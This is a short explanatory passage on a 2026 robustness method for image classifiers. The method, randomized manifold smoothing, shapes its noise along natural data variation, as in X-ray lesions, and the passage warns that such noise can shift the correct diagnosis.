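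*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead changes the shape of the noise. Standard randomized smoothing adds equal noise in every direction and combines the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The new method adds more noise in the directions where similar pictures in the data differ. In an X-ray, for example, it might make a lesion slightly larger or smaller instead of adding speckles. This noise fits natural variation better than a fixed distance does, but natural variation can also change the correct label. If the similar pictures include both healthy and diseased patients, some of the noise will move a picture from one diagnosis towards the other.
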